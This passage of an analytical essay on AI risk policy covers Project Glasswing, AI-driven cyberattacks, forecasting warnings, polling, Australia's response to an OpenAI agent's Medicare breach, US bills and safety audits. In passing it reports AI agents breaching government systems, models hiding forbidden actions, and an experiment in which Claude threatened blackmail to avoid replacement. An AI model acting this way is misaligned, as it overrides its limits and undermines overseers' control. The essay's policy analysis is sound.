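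The ledger probably omits most of the repairs because it does not seem to cover the partners' own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than the whole ledger records. Anthropic's figures are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, while its ledger listed 202.

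Repairing a flaw does not necessarily prevent an attack, because attackers might never have found the flaw or had any use for it. Garrity also compared the severity ratings in the ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

#### Attacks since April

By November, VulnCheck knew of 442 published flaws that Anthropic or its project had found, and attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But few flaws would be exploited if maintainers had repaired them in time, too. The count also excludes the flaws that worried Anthropic most, those that attackers might find using a similar model.

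Broader figures suggest that attacks are increasing. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The researchers think attackers are mainly using AI to exploit known flaws faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a smaller increase of 10% in the first half of the year, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%.

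In November, Google described the first attacks in which AI found and exploited flaws with no human involved. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system compared a program's code before and after a fix, worked out what the flaw had been, then wrote an exploit and ran it. A fix can therefore help attackers break into computers that don't have it yet, so Glasswing's fixes protect only people who update quickly.

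These attacks are some evidence that the harm is delayed. Anthropic's main fear was that someone would release a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards. Attacks "could occur much more often" after such a release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A few months without a disaster under restricted access are a poor test of that fear. However, the security company Recorded Future (2026) found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of the year were adding it to their existing methods.

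Some harm has probably gone unnoticed. Google learned of the automated system because its operator had left a server exposed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. It includes only reported attacks, so the true number could be much higher, and part of the rise may come from closer attention.

It can be hard to assign credit for stopping even a single attack. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for a flaw that the software's developer did not know about, and planned to use it widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented that use. But SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals made errors that probably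 hindered them.

The evidence so far suggests that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify some caution. Its users fixed hundreds of flaws, but nobody has shown that Project Glasswing prevented a major attack. Anthropic later gave about 150 more organizations access, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could check whether attackers exploited fewer flaws in the software of organizations that got access in April than in the software of similar organizations that got it later.

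### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics call warnings like these hype. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI models, so a warning that one of their models is dangerously capable also advertises it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos Preview drew complaints of alarmism, wrote that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

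Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, says people have asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about earlier GPT models. She does not know of anyone who did. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 comes close, but the company was worried about spam and fake news, not a catastrophe. Grace regrets that her instinct is to deny the charge, because denying it implies that a single false alarm would be shameful. AI researchers in the survey described earlier feared this kind of criticism.

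In Grace's view, a sensible lookout should raise many false alarms. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as running out for nothing, it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms to catch one real wolf. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes a similar point about a boy who gives a probability with each warning. If he gives 20 separate warnings at 5% and is right about the odds, there is still a 36% chance that no wolf comes.

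But a warning also burdens the people who respond to it. Neighbors who own no sheep might reasonably stop coming after ten false alarms, even if the shepherd would want them to come 99 times. Warnings about AI can likewise burden people who had no say in them, such as volunteers who have to read thousands of reports of flaws.

Grace's solution is to record the probabilities that people give and score them over time. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 possible disasters a 5% chance and a skeptic gives each 1%. If none of them happens, the record favors the skeptic, but only by about 2.3 to 1:

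(0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3

If both give the same odds for one more disaster and it happens, the record favors the first forecaster by about 2.2 to 1. Scoring forecasts this way is much fairer than mocking every false alarm, but when the events are rare, it takes a long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Nobody can build a record on a catastrophe that would happen only once. Forecasters would have to be scored on smaller events, such as the number of AI attacks next year, and someone who predicts those well may still be wrong about the catastrophe.

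### What a warner could say in advance

The critics' strongest point is that nobody can test a warning if people would take an attack as proof that it was right and a year without one as proof that the precautions worked.

Probability theory supports the critics on this point. For the observer who began at 50% and remembered the precautions, a disaster would have raised the estimate to 100%, so the absence of one had to lower it, in this case to about 47%. People who issue warnings are making a mistake if they become more confident both after a disaster and after a year without one.

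Warners can avoid this by saying beforehand what would show that they were wrong. Before Y2K, Quiggin predicted that even unprepared countries would be fine, which anyone could check in January 2000. Anthropic's April announcement promised a public report within 90 days on what the company had learned and fixed, but it gave no probability or date for the attacks it feared. It could have published a forecast like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

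- If anyone releases a model this capable without safeguards, there is a 70% chance that attackers will exploit at least twice as many flaws in the following year as they did in 2025, by Google's count.
- If nobody does, the chance is 20%.
- Organizations with early access will have fewer flaws exploited than similar organizations without it.
- If such a model comes out and the count does not double, we will lower our estimate of the danger.
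- If organizations with early access do no better than the others, we will not claim that the project protected them.

The forecast separates the danger from the precautions, so a year with few or no attacks could be evidence against either one. It also specifies who will count the attacks, which makes it harder for the company to change the definition of an attack afterward. The count would still miss undetected attacks, so Anthropic could schedule a second one a year or two later, after investigators have had time to find them.

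## Support for AI safety work among voters, governments and companies

A company that publishes a forecast like this one can be proved wrong in public, and its competitors can avoid that risk by publishing nothing. Companies would be more likely to publish such forecasts if a government required all of them to, and governments are more likely to act on a danger that voters care about.

### What American voters say about AI

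*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

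Other polls from September and October had similar results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey in which half the voters said AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76% put safety ahead of innovation and 12% put innovation first.

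These findings don't show how many people would vote based on AI safety. Adults in the September poll rated the government's goals one at a time, and gave protecting workers about the same importance as keeping AI under human control. Someone can rate both as extremely important and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Many likely voters also had no settled opinion on AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 29% were unsure what they thought of President Trump's handling of it, compared with only 2% who were unsure about his performance as president.

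Voters who care about AI safety may not know whom to reward. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Gilens and colleagues, by contrast, told participants in their governor experiment who had paid for prevention.

Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, but AI may have had little to do with it. Fewer likely voters disapproved of his AI policy (52%) than of his work as president (61%). Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers did become an issue in several major races, but a candidate can oppose a data center because of electricity bills and have no policy on dangerous models. One truck driver told them his main worry about AI was losing his job.

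AI safety has one political advantage over levees, which taxpayers fund. Companies would pay much of the cost of testing their models, so a politician can require tests without a large tax increase. But Trump argues that slowing AI development would give China an advantage, and companies that expect to lose sales can lobby against the rules.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, and it told the government in September. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agent had breached at least four Australian government websites, though OpenAI says the agent compromised no private information.

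Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were minor, but that in other areas "there might be more serious implications". Dillon would call this a vulnerable near miss, because Albanese stressed how much worse it could have been. When the public learned that AI agents had also hacked US government websites, he repeated his call for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

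The Australian government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also announced a new AI safety regulator, which could penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report cyber incidents. One recommendation was to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm that its developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

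The prime minister's department confirms in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the breach triggered the review. But the government had already been calling for tighter regulation and preparing AI laws to start in 2027, so the breach probably made its plans stricter and more urgent. The breach's influence is clearest in the push for mandatory incident reports, since the government had waited three months to hear about the breach. Reports will help only if officials act on them, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails that revealed delays in Canberra too.

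Australia also had a success in prevention that October. Security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the government took several websites offline to repair them. Information Age notes that the cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, did not mention these repairs at the November press conference, although he talked about the need to find flaws before others do. One press conference is weak evidence, but it fits the usual pattern of repairs getting little attention while a breach prompts a national review.

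### Three American bills

American officials began to take AI risk more seriously without a disaster. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large AI developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

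By September, senators from both parties were demanding a vote on another AI bill amid what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) calls a panic. The alarm did not quickly produce laws. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senate leaders had set no timetable for a vote, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

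*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compared three proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
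| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It has the only Republican backer of any of the three bills. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long given how quickly AI is improving.

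#### Money for testing

Any of these laws would need people to carry it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The head of the Australian Computer Society criticized Australia's plans on similar grounds, asking where the qualified testers were.

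Governments started their AI safety institutes with small budgets. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its institute in 2023. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. Australia announced A$29.9 million in 2025. For comparison, Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and that leaves out most of the computing costs of its Gemini models.

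### What companies promise and what they fund

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which would spend the next four years working out how to control AI smarter than people. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it, moving its remaining members to other groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

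The promise was weak even as written. OpenAI published no schedule and no accounts, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. The 20% also applied only to the computing power the company had in July 2023. If a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise and 1,000 units four years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

This history does not show how much OpenAI or its competitors spend on safety in 2026, and companies publish too little to work it out. DeepMind's £1.3 billion covers all its work, not only safety. Staffing estimates exist for some kinds of research. The *Shallow review* page on *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, at universities as well as companies, are trying to work out how AI models function internally.

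#### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how AI models work. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team now favors research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check because newer models can solve more problems without it. Fully explaining how a model works has also proved difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into text already help Anthropic monitor its models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

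These are reasons to think the new work will do more good, so the change is not evidence that Anthropic is neglecting prevention. Catching a model's misbehavior today is prevention too. The change somewhat resembles the capability trap, since investigating incidents takes time the team could spend avoiding later ones. But factory managers in the trap neglect maintenance that is known to work, whereas nobody knows whether it is possible to fully understand a large model.

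*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made. Both teams may have learned the same thing about the research. But they also work for companies that compete to release models quickly, so their agreement does not rule out commercial pressure as a cause.

#### Asking for rules

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to want rules that bind everyone, and some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

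Companies still have a stake in what the rules require. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and saw it as a victory for the company's business interests over its concern for safety. Anthropic may instead have thought that a weaker bill was more likely to pass, so the draft alone does not establish its motives.

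### How AI differs from floods and Y2K

| | River floods | Y2K | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before a disaster | Decades of river records | Tests with the clock set forward | Small incidents and laboratory tests |
| Deadline for precautions | None | January 1, 2000 | None |
| Main cost of precautions | Taxes, and land people can't build on | Repairs and new systems | Research, testing and delayed sales |
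| Who could punish neglect after the worst case | Voters | Customers, courts and shareholders | Possibly nobody |

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from that month on unintended actions by the company's own models. A town can go decades without a flood to remind people of the risk, but AI companies and officials have had several reminders in a single year. That should make it easier to argue for precautions before anything worse happens.

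Small incidents can also reassure people. An official who reads about 19 cases with little harm might conclude that AI failures are harmless, much as people who had escaped a flood by luck bought less insurance. The incidents also provide little evidence about the odds of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website has shown that it can ignore limits, but it may be far from able to resist its developers when they try to shut it down.

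The lack of a deadline makes delay easier. An AI company can always plan to do more testing before it releases the next model. If the current model causes no trouble, the company may take that as evidence that the tests it put off were unnecessary.

### When nobody would be left to punish neglect

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the American law professor Jonathan Wiener argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes partly because they cannot learn from experience. Fishermen who overfish can see their catches shrink and agree on limits, but people have no memory of a catastrophe that has never happened. They also tend to become numb when the number of possible deaths is very large. The threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster would destroy the courts and voters who could carry it out.

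By the earlier formula, an expert who cares only about avoiding blame would stay silent about a disaster that would kill everyone, even if its probability were 90%. Nobody would be left to blame the expert. A politician who cared only about re-election would ignore the danger for the same reason.

Real politicians do not want to die or lose their families, which gives them a reason to act that the formula leaves out. But each controls only a small part of the risk, while any backlash against a costly precaution falls on them personally.

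Punishment can be too weak even when society survives. Suppose a company would profit by $100 million a week from a new model, and a three-week safety test would reduce by one percentage point the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage.

- Cost of the test to the company: 3 × $100 million = $300 million
- Average damage prevented: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion
- Average saving to a company that has only $20 billion to lose: 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

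The test is worthwhile for the public, but a company that cared only about money would skip it. Making developers liable, as the SAFE AI Act would, helps only up to the amount they can pay. Requiring the test avoids this problem because the government enforces the requirement before any accident.

Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. The 2026 polls show that most Americans already want the government to keep AI under control. This does not prove Wiener wrong, because many of them may be thinking of things they have seen or expect soon, such as job losses, rather than rare catastrophes. He also warned that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. Trump makes this kind of argument when he claims that a slowdown would help China, and anyone who proposes a slowdown should answer it.

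### Making quiet success visible

#### Incident reports

Incident reports let outsiders learn from small failures, but simply counting them can make the companies that look hardest for incidents seem less safe. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and notices 18, while another has 60 and notices 12. If both report everything they notice, the second company appears safer. An auditor could correct for this by staging some incidents and seeing how many each company catches. If the second company caught 20% of them, the auditor could estimate from its 12 reports that it had about 60 real incidents.

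FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. The federal draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" can include events in which nobody was hurt, so companies would have to report some near misses. But the definition leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developers to evade their controls, which would be among the most useful warnings.

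Companies may also hide incidents if reporting them brings only trouble. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had to apologize to Australian members of parliament for the breach. Several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted. Australia's proposed penalties for late reports would make silence risky too, provided that someone else can discover the incident.

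#### Outside audits

Auditors can examine a company's precautions even in a year when nothing goes wrong. The White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors had influence before Y2K, when they threatened not to approve companies' accounts. But auditors who depend on AI companies for business may hesitate to fail them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to check.

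#### Goals and thresholds set in advance

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with its bounties for safeguards against biological weapons.

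Anthropic could therefore claim a success without waiting for an attack, and the bounty hunters gave it a basis for comparison. However, it chose the goal and judged the result itself, and finding more jailbreaks does not show how many attacks it prevented. Dutch dike standards are stronger because parliament set them and officials have to act when a dike fails.

#### Demonstrations

Researchers can also show people a danger under controlled conditions. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude played an assistant at a fictional company and, to avoid being replaced, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point was to get results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Such experiments can make a risk vivid without hurting anyone. But the most dramatic scenario may not be the most likely one, and critics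 can fairly ask how much of it the researchers arranged.

#### When measurable work crowds out the rest

All these methods reward work whose results can be counted or shown. As in the multitask model, a company that gives bonuses for finding jailbreaks or passing audits may get less research on problems that nobody can yet measure. A team could look more productive every quarter while learning little about whether a future model would deceive the team.

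To manage this tradeoff, DeepMind's researchers recommend checking most work against a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for the real one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they also acknowledge that curiosity-driven research can be very effective but can get stuck on unproductive questions, so they advise setting a time limit on it. That limit could end a project too early if the important result takes years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy would be to give the long-term questions to a separate group on fixed salaries, with no bonus for jailbreaks or other easily counted results.
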